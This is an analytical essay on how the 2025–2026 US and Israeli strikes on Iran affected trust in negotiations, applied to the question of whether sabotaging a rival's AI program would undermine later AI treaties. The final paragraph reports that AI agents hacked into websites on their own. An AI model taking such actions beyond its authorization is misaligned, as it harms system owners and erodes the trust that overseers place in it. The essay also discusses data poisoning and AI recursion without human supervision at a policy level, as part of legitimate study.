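Under the nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran limited its uranium enrichment and accepted closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored the sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then exceeded them step by step. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to the roughly 90 percent used in weapons.

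When the Biden administration tried to restore the 2015 nuclear deal in 2021 and 2022, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave it again. Biden could not give one. So Iran already distrusted the American promise of sanctions relief before anyone had bombed its nuclear sites.

Trump reopened talks with Iran, mediated by Oman, in April 2025 after demanding an agreement within about two months. On June 13, two days before the next round, Israel began bombing the country and killed military commanders and nuclear scientists. The United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on June 21, according to The Tribune's *How are we going to trust US again*.

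American officials denied taking part in the Israeli operation. Before the American strikes, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told NBC that Washington might have used the talks as cover for the operation, according to Avaz's *Aragči: Nismo sigurni možemo li ponovo vjerovati Americi*. He called this a betrayal of diplomacy. He also complained that the American envoy, Steve Witkoff, changed his position at every meeting, though the two men were still exchanging messages.

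Iran had not complied with the American demand, however. Araghchi said he had told Witkoff several times that Iran would not stop enriching uranium. Because the deadline had passed, an observer could conclude that Washington had carried out a threat rather than broken an assurance. But a date had been set for the next round of talks, which implied that Iran could still bargain until then. The February 2026 attack is harder to explain as a threat carried out, because it followed a ceasefire and new talks.

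### A second war and a short-lived memorandum

A ceasefire stopped the fighting on June 24, 2025. Two weeks later, Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, told the American interviewer Tucker Carlson that Iran saw "no problem in reentering the negotiations", but asked how it could trust the United States again. Iran International reported that members of parliament attacked him for separating Israel's actions from American responsibility.

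Araghchi told CNN on February 1, 2026 that Iran had lost trust in the United States as a negotiating partner, but he described contacts through friendly governments as fruitful in the same interview, which the Greek site in.gr covered. Later that month, he said that Iran could pledge not to seek nuclear weapons. He would discuss only the nuclear program with Washington, not Iran's missiles or regional allies, according to Tiền Phong's *Iran sẵn sàng cả biện pháp ngoại giao và quân sự*.

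The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, and the opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Like the strikes of June 2025, these attacks came during active negotiations, as WDEF's *Iran’s president says previous attacks during negotiations have led to “complete distrust”* noted. Iran responded by restricting traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil.

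In March Araghchi rejected calls for a ceasefire, telling NBC that the United States and Israel had already broken the one that ended the 2025 war, according to WFMJ's *Iran's foreign minister rejects calls for a ceasefire*. But Iran accepted a ceasefire in April. On April 11 Pakistan hosted face-to-face talks between Iran and the United States, Pakistan's ambassador to Qatar recalled in Georgetown University in Qatar's *How Pakistan brought Iran and the United States to the table*.

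By mid-May the talks were on hold. Araghchi said Iran had "no trust" in Washington and would negotiate only if the Americans were serious (Al Arabiya, *Iran has 'no trust' in US*, 2026). Trump had just dismissed Iran's latest proposal as "garbage", although it reportedly included some nuclear concessions (Fortune, *Iran foreign minister on dealings with Trump*, 2026). A month later the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding to end the war.

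The memorandum lasted only weeks before Iran suspended it in July amid a disagreement over the strait. By late August Trump had lost interest in reviving it on the original terms and preferred economic pressure, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). The American navy blockaded Iranian ports and helped tankers through the strait. Iran demanded that ships use its route and coordinate with its forces, and it reported that several vessels had struck mines.

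Negotiators tried again in New York in September. The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026) described a plan under discussion in which Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz and the United States would lift its blockade in stages. American officials spoke of progress in indirect talks early in November, according to Gulf News' *US signals 'progress' in talks with Iran to avert renewed war* (2026).

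In early December the talks were still deadlocked, with Qatar and Pakistan mediating. On December 4 Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until Washington met seven conditions. These included an end to the blockade, the withdrawal of American forces from around Iran, compensation for war damage and the lifting of sanctions (Shafaq News, *Iran's Rezaei rejects concessions on Strait of Hormuz*, 2026).

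### What Iran's leaders say, and what they ask for

In an Al Jazeera interview in late September, Pezeshkian said Iran no longer had faith in Washington "after the attacks and sanctions that have followed all negotiations". He added that Qatar and Pakistan were carrying Iran's messages to Washington, according to The Times of Israel's *Pezeshkian: Qatari-Pakistani mediation ongoing*. He told CBS that both sides must keep to what they had put in writing and that the United States had to show it did not mean to overthrow his government. "Why, then, does it bomb us in the middle of negotiations?" he asked, according to Aydogan's *Pezeshkian says Iran wants peace, 'distrust' of US remains* (2026).

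Araghchi told NBC on September 27 that Iran had "no reason to come back to diplomacy" with the Trump administration, but that he was still trying. Asked whether he trusted Trump, he answered, "Well, we trust ourselves." Both quotations are from Israel National News' *Iran warns US of 'doomsday war,' claims it has changed military tactics*.

Iranian leaders have reason to say such things whether or not they believe them, so Iran's proposals are better evidence of their views than their speeches are. A government that presents itself as the injured party can ask the other side to act first, and Pezeshkian also has to answer critics at home who think he negotiates too readily.

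The plan Araghchi described on NBC would have taken seven days. The United States would release frozen Iranian assets, remove restrictions on oil sales and end the war within four or five days. Iran would reopen the strait on the sixth day, and talks on a final agreement would resume on the seventh. The Bulgarian newspaper Standart reported that mediators later proposed cutting the plan to two days, and that Araghchi said it could even take two hours. The United States would still have to act first.

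The plan left the nuclear program until later. Araghchi said that Iran had offered arrangements in 2025 and 2026 for its uranium enriched to 60 percent, and might consider them again if Washington showed goodwill.

A distrustful government would choose this order. Iran can close the strait again quickly if the United States cheats, but it would need a long time to replace uranium shipped abroad. In February Araghchi wanted to discuss only the nuclear program, but by September he wanted to leave it until the end. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the war had also created more urgent problems, and any negotiator may prefer to hold back a valuable concession.

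### Inspectors after a strike

The day after the June 2025 ceasefire, Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA until the country's nuclear sites and scientists were safe. Pezeshkian signed the law on July 2, and the agency's remaining inspectors left Iran that week. Some came back in August. In September, Araghchi and the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, agreed in Cairo on steps for resuming inspections. Iran declared the agreement void in November, after the IAEA's board demanded information about the bombed sites.

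By then inspectors had visited undamaged facilities about a dozen times but had seen none of the three sites the United States bombed. They also could not confirm where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was. The IAEA had estimated the stockpile at about 440 kilograms just before the attacks, enough for around ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Any agreement to limit the stockpile would now have to begin by establishing how much is left.

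Iranian officials partly blamed the IAEA for the attacks. The agency's board had declared Iran in breach of its inspection obligations on June 12, 2025, the day before Israel attacked, and the officials called that decision a pretext. Some also accused inspectors of passing information to Israel, which the agency denied.

Inspections have helped an attacker before. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. The military analyst William Arkin argued that knowledge gained through the inspections had shaped the target list for the American and British strikes of December 1998. The public evidence that inspections helped attackers in Iran is weaker. The United States, Britain and France used their own intelligence to expose the Fordow site in 2009, before any inspector had entered it.

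In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained that monitoring thorough enough to prove a state's compliance may also show a rival where to strike. A past attack makes this problem worse, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a state thinks that shutting inspectors out would leave it with a 20 percent chance of being attacked, because its rival would suspect the worst. An attack would destroy 30 percent of its program without inspectors' data and 90 percent with it. The expected loss from shutting inspectors out is therefore 6 percent of the program. If the state believes that letting them in would cut the risk of attack to 5 percent, its expected loss would be 4.5 percent, so it should let them in. If it has just been attacked during negotiations and believes that letting inspectors in would cut the risk only to 10 percent, its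 expected loss would be 9 percent, so it should keep them out.

A state that keeps inspectors out also makes suspicions about it harder to disprove. In late November 2026 Israel's defense minister said that Iran was developing chemical weapons but did not say where. Iran called the claim propaganda, and outsiders had little independent evidence to judge it by.

### Did the strikes destroy trust?

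Trump believed pressure was working. In mid-September he said that Iran wanted an agreement "quickly and badly", according to The National's *Iran dismisses US talks as Strait of Hormuz crisis deepens* (2026). Some of the record supports him. Iran reportedly offered nuclear concessions in May 2026 and signed a memorandum in June, less than four months after the United States and Israel had killed its supreme leader.

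Iran was already negotiating before each attack, so the strikes did not cause it to negotiate. There is also little sign that they won the United States better terms. Araghchi said Iran had offered arrangements for its uranium before the 2026 war began. After signing the memorandum, Pezeshkian said Iran would "never, ever negotiate with anyone over our defense capability", Iran International reported. Iran had also found that it could use the strait to apply pressure, which it had not done in the earlier talks.

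A threat of force achieved more in Syria in 2013. The United States threatened to bomb Syria after a chemical attack near Damascus, and within weeks Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons. President Obama then called off the strike, so Syria did get the safety the agreement implied. Even this success was incomplete, because Syria hid part of its stockpile and used chemical weapons again.

Another explanation is that Iran distrusted the United States long before the strikes. The title of the Stimson Center's *The wall of mistrust grows thicker between the US and Iran* implies that the 2025 war added to existing distrust. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *To Reach a New Nuclear Agreement, Washington Must Win Tehran's Trust* likewise describes the war as further damaging American standing. Pezeshkian listed sanctions alongside the attacks, and Iran had been asking for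 guarantees since the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal in 2018.

The 2018 withdrawal gave Iran reason to doubt that sanctions relief would outlast a president, while the strikes of 2025 and 2026 gave it reason to doubt that the United States would refrain from attacking during negotiations or respect a ceasefire afterward. Trump has done little to remove the second doubt. Rediff's *Iran is fully prepared for doomsday war with US* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that he told aides he expected to resume bombing after the November midterm elections.

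The strikes therefore damaged trust without destroying it. Iran still signed a memorandum and kept proposing exchanges that each side could check within days. The strikes probably made it harder to persuade Iran to give up its uranium, which was the concession Trump most wanted and the one Iran could least easily reverse. But the campaign's illegality may have contributed little to this, because Iran would have had much the same reason to fear another attack if the Security Council had authorized the first.

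### What other governments concluded about disarming

North Korea drew a lesson about disarming long before the strikes on Iran. When Western aircraft bombed Libya in March 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the agreement by which Libya gave up its weapons programs had been a way of disarming the country before attacking it. The Security Council had authorized force to protect Libyan civilians, so North Korea's lesson didn't depend on the bombing being unlawful from the start, though critics argued that NATO exceeded this mandate when it helped overthrow Gaddafi.

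In September 2025, three months after the strikes on Iran, Kim Jong Un told North Korea's parliament that the world knew what the United States did to countries once it had made them give up their nuclear weapons and disarm. The remark fits Libya better than Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to give up. Kim also said he was willing to talk to Washington if it stopped demanding that North Korea give up its nuclear weapons.

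The strikes probably changed North Korea's policy very little. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006 and passed a law in 2022 declaring its nuclear status irreversible. It has good reason to present a decision it made long ago as a response to the latest American attack.

Ukraine's complaint is more direct, because Russia had promised not to attack it. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory, and in the Budapest Memorandum Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014. In December 2024 Ukraine's foreign ministry called the memorandum "a monument to short-sightedness in strategic security decision-making".

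A government still deciding whether to build a nuclear weapon would provide better evidence of what governments learned from the strikes, but its officials have good reason to keep their thinking secret. Iran has not openly chosen to build one. Araghchi told NBC in September 2026 that Iran's enrichment was lawful under the NPT and that the country had not violated the treaty.

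## Would striking a rival's AI program spoil later talks on AI limits?

In the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that governments deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage the projects involved and, at the extreme, to attack data centers. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

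No government has admitted attacking another country's AI program to hold it back. A government that did attack one would probably have to negotiate with its victim afterward. Sabotage could slow AI progress but is unlikely to halt it for good, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out, and a country that rebuilt its data centers would be as alarming as before. An AI treaty between the two would then be as closely related to the attack, in subject and partner, as the nuclear talks between Washington and Tehran were to the strikes on Iran.

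### Deterrence by sabotage

Superintelligence would be AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly every mental task. A state with sole control of it might invent new weapons faster than others could counter them, and might even be able to disarm its nuclear rivals. A state that lost control of it could endanger everyone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect other powers to see either outcome as a threat to their survival.

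They also think those powers could disrupt it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) noted that the most advanced AI needs data centers so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. They added that security at most AI laboratories is lax and that a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. A government planning a bid for dominance should therefore expect its rivals to disrupt it, and may decide not to try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's Mutual Assured Destruction.

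The threatened measures range from covert sabotage of training runs (the long computations that produce an AI model) to physical destruction of the equipment. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to explain these measures to each other and discuss which activities would trigger them. The main trigger they propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research on their own with barely any human supervision.

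MAIM only loosely resembles nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to destroy a country that has already attacked it, whereas under MAIM a state would act first, once it judged a rival's project to be an imminent threat. In September 2025, after the first strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and before the second war, Hendrycks and Khoja drew a closer parallel with "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". Iran has since made its uranium the last thing it is willing to discuss.

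### What the critics say

In a 2025 RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr objected that threatening sabotage is unilateral and coercive. They also doubted that the threat would work, because a government that gives up an AI project is about as badly off as one whose project a rival wrecks. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the threat can still steer a rival away from the riskiest methods and make it divert money from research to protecting its data centers.

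The objection also matters after an attack, because a later treaty would have to leave the victim with an AI program worth having.

Political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that the United States and China cannot see each other's AI research well, so one could miss a dangerous breakthrough, or mistake ordinary work for a bid for dominance and sabotage it. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this raises the risk of conflict, but they blame the race for superintelligence rather than their proposal. A mistaken strike would probably do the most harm to later talks, because the victim would have been attacked despite staying within the limits.

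Critics also disagree with Hendrycks and Khoja about speed. Peter Wildeford, who argued against the scheme in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, and his colleague Oscar Delaney questioned whether either country could pull decisively ahead, since the two are probably only months apart. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) feared instead that a recursion could finish within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja think it would take months or years.

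Some critics would avoid threats of preventive attack altogether. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggested that the two powers rely on mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also published by RAND, proposed making the American AI industry and the things it depends on harder to disrupt, much as the superpowers stabilized their nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. A government that expects to survive a rival's lead has less reason to strike, so it is less likely to have to rebuild trust later.

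Hendrycks and Khoja say more than these critics do about later agreements. They call escalation ladders, transparency and verification "the scaffolding for legitimately enforceable agreements", and they doubt that governments would quickly accept inspections without strong pressure. But they mostly discuss threats that work, and say much less about how the two countries would negotiate after one of them had carried out a threat. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, reads *Superintelligence Strategy* partly as a forecast that great powers will forcibly stop rivals from racing to superintelligence. If the forecast is right, governments will face the problem of negotiating after the use of force, whatever they think of the proposal.

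### Would an attack on an AI program be lawful?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a kind of self-defense. They expect international norms to change as governments understand the danger.

The law does not currently support strikes on a rival's AI program. The law professors Gary Corn and Eric Jensen concluded in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to amount to an armed attack on the United States, or to an imminent one. They were writing before *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, about China's general push to lead in AI. They did not address a final dash to superintelligence, where the case for self-defense would be stronger. Still, on the majority reading, bombing the data centers behind a bid for dominance would be a preventive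 strike and a use-of-force violation unless the Security Council had authorized it. The United States, China and Russia can each veto that authorization.

Bombing a data center is sometimes legal once a war is under way. According to *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), a data center that serves both civilians and the military may be a legitimate target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. In March 2026, Iran struck Amazon facilities in the Gulf amid claims that commercial data centers were supporting military targeting (Buzatu 2026, *Bombing Clouds*). The rules on targets only limit what a state may hit during a war, and don't give it the right to start one.

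### Would the strike predict a broken treaty?

Downs and Jones argued that when a state breaks an agreement, other states should trust it less only in agreements that are subject to the same pressures and that it values no more than the one it broke.

An AI treaty clearly meets the same-cause condition, because fear of the rival's AI would drive the strike and could later lead the attacker to break the treaty. The attacker might bomb the data centers again if it suspected cheating, or secretly resume its own research to avoid falling behind.

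The value condition is harder to judge. A defender of the attacker could say that the attacker cared little about peace with an old enemy but would care a great deal about a treaty that removed the danger it feared. The strike would have shown how much that danger mattered to it. On this view, the attacker values the treaty more than the commitment it broke, so the victim should not infer much from the strike.

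A strike might instead spoil later talks by showing how much the attacker would risk out of fear. If the United States bombed data centers in China, it would risk war with a nuclear power and the loss of one of its largest trading partners. A government frightened enough to do that would hardly hesitate to break a treaty, which would do it less harm.

The attacker would also value the treaty highly only while it believed the other side was complying. If it came to suspect a hidden project, even wrongly, it would see the treaty as almost worthless and its own compliance as more dangerous. The victim therefore has good reason to distrust the attacker, unless monitoring is good enough to keep the attacker's suspicions low.

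### The victim, the allies and the other AI powers

The struck state would have the most reason to doubt the attacker, though it may not have trusted the attacker much to begin with. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. If rivals already trust each other's assurances that little, an attack destroys little trust. The struck state might also refuse to negotiate because it is angry or wants to retaliate, perhaps by sabotaging the attacker's own data centers. Downs and Jones's test would help distinguish these motives from distrust. A government that refuses all contact on AI but still relies on the attacker for food or medicine is probably retaliating, while one that offers to talk but hides its chips is protecting itself.

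The attacker would also have doubts about the struck state, which would now have more reason to hide its research, as Iraq did after the Osirak raid.

Allies of the attacker would hardly expect it to bomb them, but they would have reason to ask whether it would still limit its own AI after destroying its main rival's program. A state in the lead gains the least from limits, so allies could doubt its promise without concluding anything about its character. Some might approve of the strike and still want inspectors in the attacker's laboratories. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that allies would be alarmed if a friendly state let AI systems design their own successors, since a loss of control would threaten them too. Allies' support would matter because the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan supply much of the machinery and manufacturing behind the most advanced chips, and a treaty that tracked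 chips could not do without them.

Other countries with AI ambitions, such as India or the Gulf states, would want to know whether the victim could have avoided the attack. Suppose the attacker had named a fully autonomous research project as its red line, warned the victim more than once, struck after the victim had clearly crossed the line, and then stopped. A smaller AI power would know how to avoid being attacked, and might welcome a treaty that put the same line in writing. If the line had been vague, the smaller power could not tell whether its next data center would make it a target.

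Hendrycks and Khoja defend some vagueness about red lines. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. Such vagueness may deter attacks, but it doesn't reassure anyone. A country unsure where the line is may protect its data centers better and reveal less about them. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable.

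### An open strike or deniable sabotage

Corn and Jensen thought that poisoning data, which means corrupting the material an AI system learns from, would probably not count as a use of force, and neither would most cyber operations, including many disruptive ones. An operation might still be unlawful if it was meant to coerce China in matters that are China's own to decide. Corn and Jensen said that international law would not entirely rule out such operations, but that they were not recommending them.

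Governments also disagree about whether merely breaking into another country's computers violates its sovereignty. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) described the trade-off behind their positions, in which a strict rule protects a state from foreign intrusions but restricts its own intrusions abroad. More governments may prefer protection as they come to see control over their own AI as part of sovereignty.

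A missile strike on a data center would almost certainly violate the ban on the use of force, while covertly corrupting training data might not. Covert sabotage should also damage trust less, because other states can hold an act against a government only to the extent that they believe it was responsible. If a victim thought there was a 50% chance that its rival had caused a failure, it would raise its estimate of the risk that the rival would break a treaty by only about half as much as if it were sure.

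This advantage lasts only while the sabotage stays secret. If proof emerged after the two countries had signed a treaty, the victim would learn that its partner had sabotaged it and lied about it. Even without proof, the victim might blame its rival for ordinary breakdowns. Training runs fail for many innocent reasons, but a government that has once found sabotage will be slow to believe that later failures are accidents.

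Secrecy also works against the purpose of MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence doesn't require the target to know who sabotaged it, because the risk of sabotage is discouraging enough. But they also want states to use small acts of sabotage to communicate rising discomfort, and the target can't respond to a message if it doesn't know who sent it or why.

The nearest precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges and came to light in 2010. Journalists and experts traced it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has admitted it. According to Corn and Jensen, many people argue that it was a use of force, though no state has formally claimed so. In 2015, Iran signed the nuclear deal with the United States and five other powers. The deal shows that a government can accept limits and inspections in an agreement with a state it believes has sabotaged the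 same program. It does not show that the sabotage was harmless, because Iran also wanted relief from sanctions and had elected a more conciliatory president. No comparable agreement has followed the open bombing of Iran in 2025 and 2026.

### What would a treaty ask the struck state to trust?

An AI treaty would probably limit computing power, because training the most advanced models takes many thousands of specialized chips, and inspectors can track chips more easily than ideas. A state that joined would have to declare its data centers and chips and let inspectors confirm that it had no secret ones. Inspectors would also need to know roughly what the chips were computing, since the same hardware can run a weather model or train a forbidden system.

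The struck state would be giving this information to a government that had already attacked such sites. It would have to trust the attacker not to use the inspections to choose its next targets, plant malicious software or steal research. It would also have to trust the attacker to keep its own AI within the limits and not to strike again.

Disclosing the locations of data centers might do less harm than disclosing nuclear sites did in Iran. The size and heat of large data centers make them hard to hide from satellites, so a rival that had attacked some would presumably know where the others were. Inspections could still reveal which buildings mattered most, how their networks were connected, and where smaller stocks of chips were kept.

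Several proposals would let a state prove compliance while revealing less. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists two, location checks on chips and AI-assisted inspections. In one form of location check, a chip answers a coded message from a server at a publicly known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. This can confirm that a chip has not left the region its owner declared, without revealing which building it is in.

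In an AI-assisted inspection, software inside the data center could examine code and records and report only a verdict on compliance. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, which inspectors could later compare with the developer's account of how the model was trained. The developer would keep its models and data confidential.

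These techniques rely less on trust in inspectors and more on trust in whoever makes the hardware and software. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over alleged security risks in a chip sold there, after members of Congress proposed requiring location checks in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. After a strike, a Chinese government would be even less likely to trust the data an American chip provides about itself. The two countries would need to design the checks together, or let each examine the other's.

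A treaty can't rule out a second attack, but it can make one less damaging to the victim. A victim that keeps its chips at home, switched off and under seal, can restart them if the attacker breaks the deal. That makes an AI limit easier to reverse than a nuclear deal that requires shipping uranium abroad. How much this helps depends on how fast AI advances. A country that loses three months of research can probably recover if superintelligence takes years to build, but possibly not if the last steps take weeks.

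### How much trust would be enough?

An example with invented numbers shows how verification could make up for lost trust. Suppose the struck state gains 10 from an AI treaty if the attacker keeps it and loses 25 if the attacker breaks it. The loss includes the research the state gave up and any help its disclosures gave to a second attack. The treaty is worth signing only if the state's trust, meaning its estimate of the chance that the attacker will comply, is higher than 25 / (10 + 25), or about 0.71.

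Before the strike, the state put the risk that the attacker would breach the treaty at 0.25. The treaty was worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 25 = 1.25 to it, so it would have signed. If the strike raised the risk to 0.34, as one breach did in the earlier example of reliable and unreliable states, the treaty would be worth 0.66 × 10 − 0.34 × 25 = −1.9. The state would refuse, although it would still think the attacker more likely than not to comply.

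Suppose better verification cuts the loss from a breach to 15, because inspectors would catch cheating early and learn little that could help an attack. The threshold falls to 15 / (10 + 15), or 0.6. Trust of 0.66 now exceeds it, and the treaty is worth 1.5 to the state, slightly more than the unverified one was before the strike.

The result depends on how far trust has fallen. A country whose data centers have just been attacked may not treat the strike as an ordinary breach. If its trust fell to 0.5, verification would have to cut the loss to less than 10, and at 0.4 to less than 7. Verification can also increase the loss if inspectors' data helps the attacker. If the loss rose to 40, the state would need trust of 0.8 to accept an agreement, and it should have refused even before the strike.

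Where technology can't help, the two sides could divide the treaty into small stages and complete each before starting the next, so that neither ever has much to lose at once. Iran has asked for a similar arrangement over the Strait of Hormuz, with the United States acting first.

### Could a strike make a treaty more believable?

Hendrycks and Khoja think wary rivals would be unlikely to agree to halt AI development voluntarily without a robust way to detect and stop violations. An attack on a rival's AI program could show that at least one state would use force to uphold such an agreement. Some advocates of a halt want the treaty itself to provide for the use of force. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about superintelligence, called in 2023 for a moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy "a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

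The argument is strongest for countries that worry about third parties. Suppose India would accept limits only if it were sure that Russia would not cheat. If the United States had already bombed a data center that crossed a red line, India would have more reason to expect Russia to comply. The struck state could benefit in the same way. In the invented example, if enforcement against other states raised its gain from the treaty from 10 to 14, the trust it needs would fall to 25 / (14 + 25), or 0.64, so trust of 0.66 would be enough even without better verification.

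However, a strike would only show that the attacker punishes others. The struck state also needs to know who would stop the attacker from cheating. Under mutual sabotage, the struck state could do this itself if it can hit back, which is plausible for China and much less so for a smaller country. A country that can't hit back would have to rely on inspections and other governments.

The timing of the strike also matters. If a state bombs a treaty member only after inspectors have found a forbidden project, others can see that compliance would have kept that member safe. But bombing during negotiations, as in Iran, suggests that even a government willing to bargain isn't safe.

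A treaty could also change the law. Corn and Jensen note that force used with the consent of the affected state does not violate the UN Charter, so members might agree in advance to let one another disable illegal data centers. Lawyers would dispute whether that consent binds a government that withdraws it just before a strike. The airstrikes Yudkowsky proposes would also hit countries outside the agreement, which would not have consented. Without Security Council authorization, bombing them would be a violation like the first strike.

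### Washington and Beijing start talking

In late September 2026, while the American navy was still blockading Iranian ports, Xi Jinping visited Washington. According to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), the summit produced two modest arrangements but no formal AI agreement. The United States and China would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), nearly match, but the American one uses "SI", short for Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", instead of "AI".

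The war was on the agenda but did not stop the deal. The White House announced that both leaders opposed tolls on international waterways and agreed that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

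Little of this had been worked out in detail by November. Just before the next summit, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* was still asking what would count as an incident and who would be at each end of the line. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On November 16 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad.

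Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Bessent then told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account was more general. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). No written statement after the talks mentioned the understanding about military decisions (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). By late November, neither government had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

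Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

China's willingness to talk about AI during the Iran war is mild evidence against the view that unlawful force damages trust everywhere. But the arrangements require China to place almost no trust in the United States. Either side can ignore a hotline, and neither has accepted a limit that the other could exploit. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024, before both campaigns against Iran, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the newer understanding goes only slightly further. Nobody can tell whether the two governments would have gone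 further without the war.

China was a bystander when the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and the attack had nothing to do with AI. A strike on Chinese data centers would hit China itself, over the technology under negotiation, and might start a war between nuclear powers. Beijing's conduct in the autumn of 2026 is therefore almost no guide to how it would negotiate after such a strike.

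The incident channel could still matter if either country took up sabotage. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche noted that AI agents from the American company OpenAI had hacked into websites on their own. If such agents got into sensitive Chinese or American systems, he wrote, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Assurances by phone would help only if the other side believed them. If Washington had once used the line to deny an act of sabotage that Beijing later traced to the United States, Chinese officials would have little reason to accept the next denial, even a true one.
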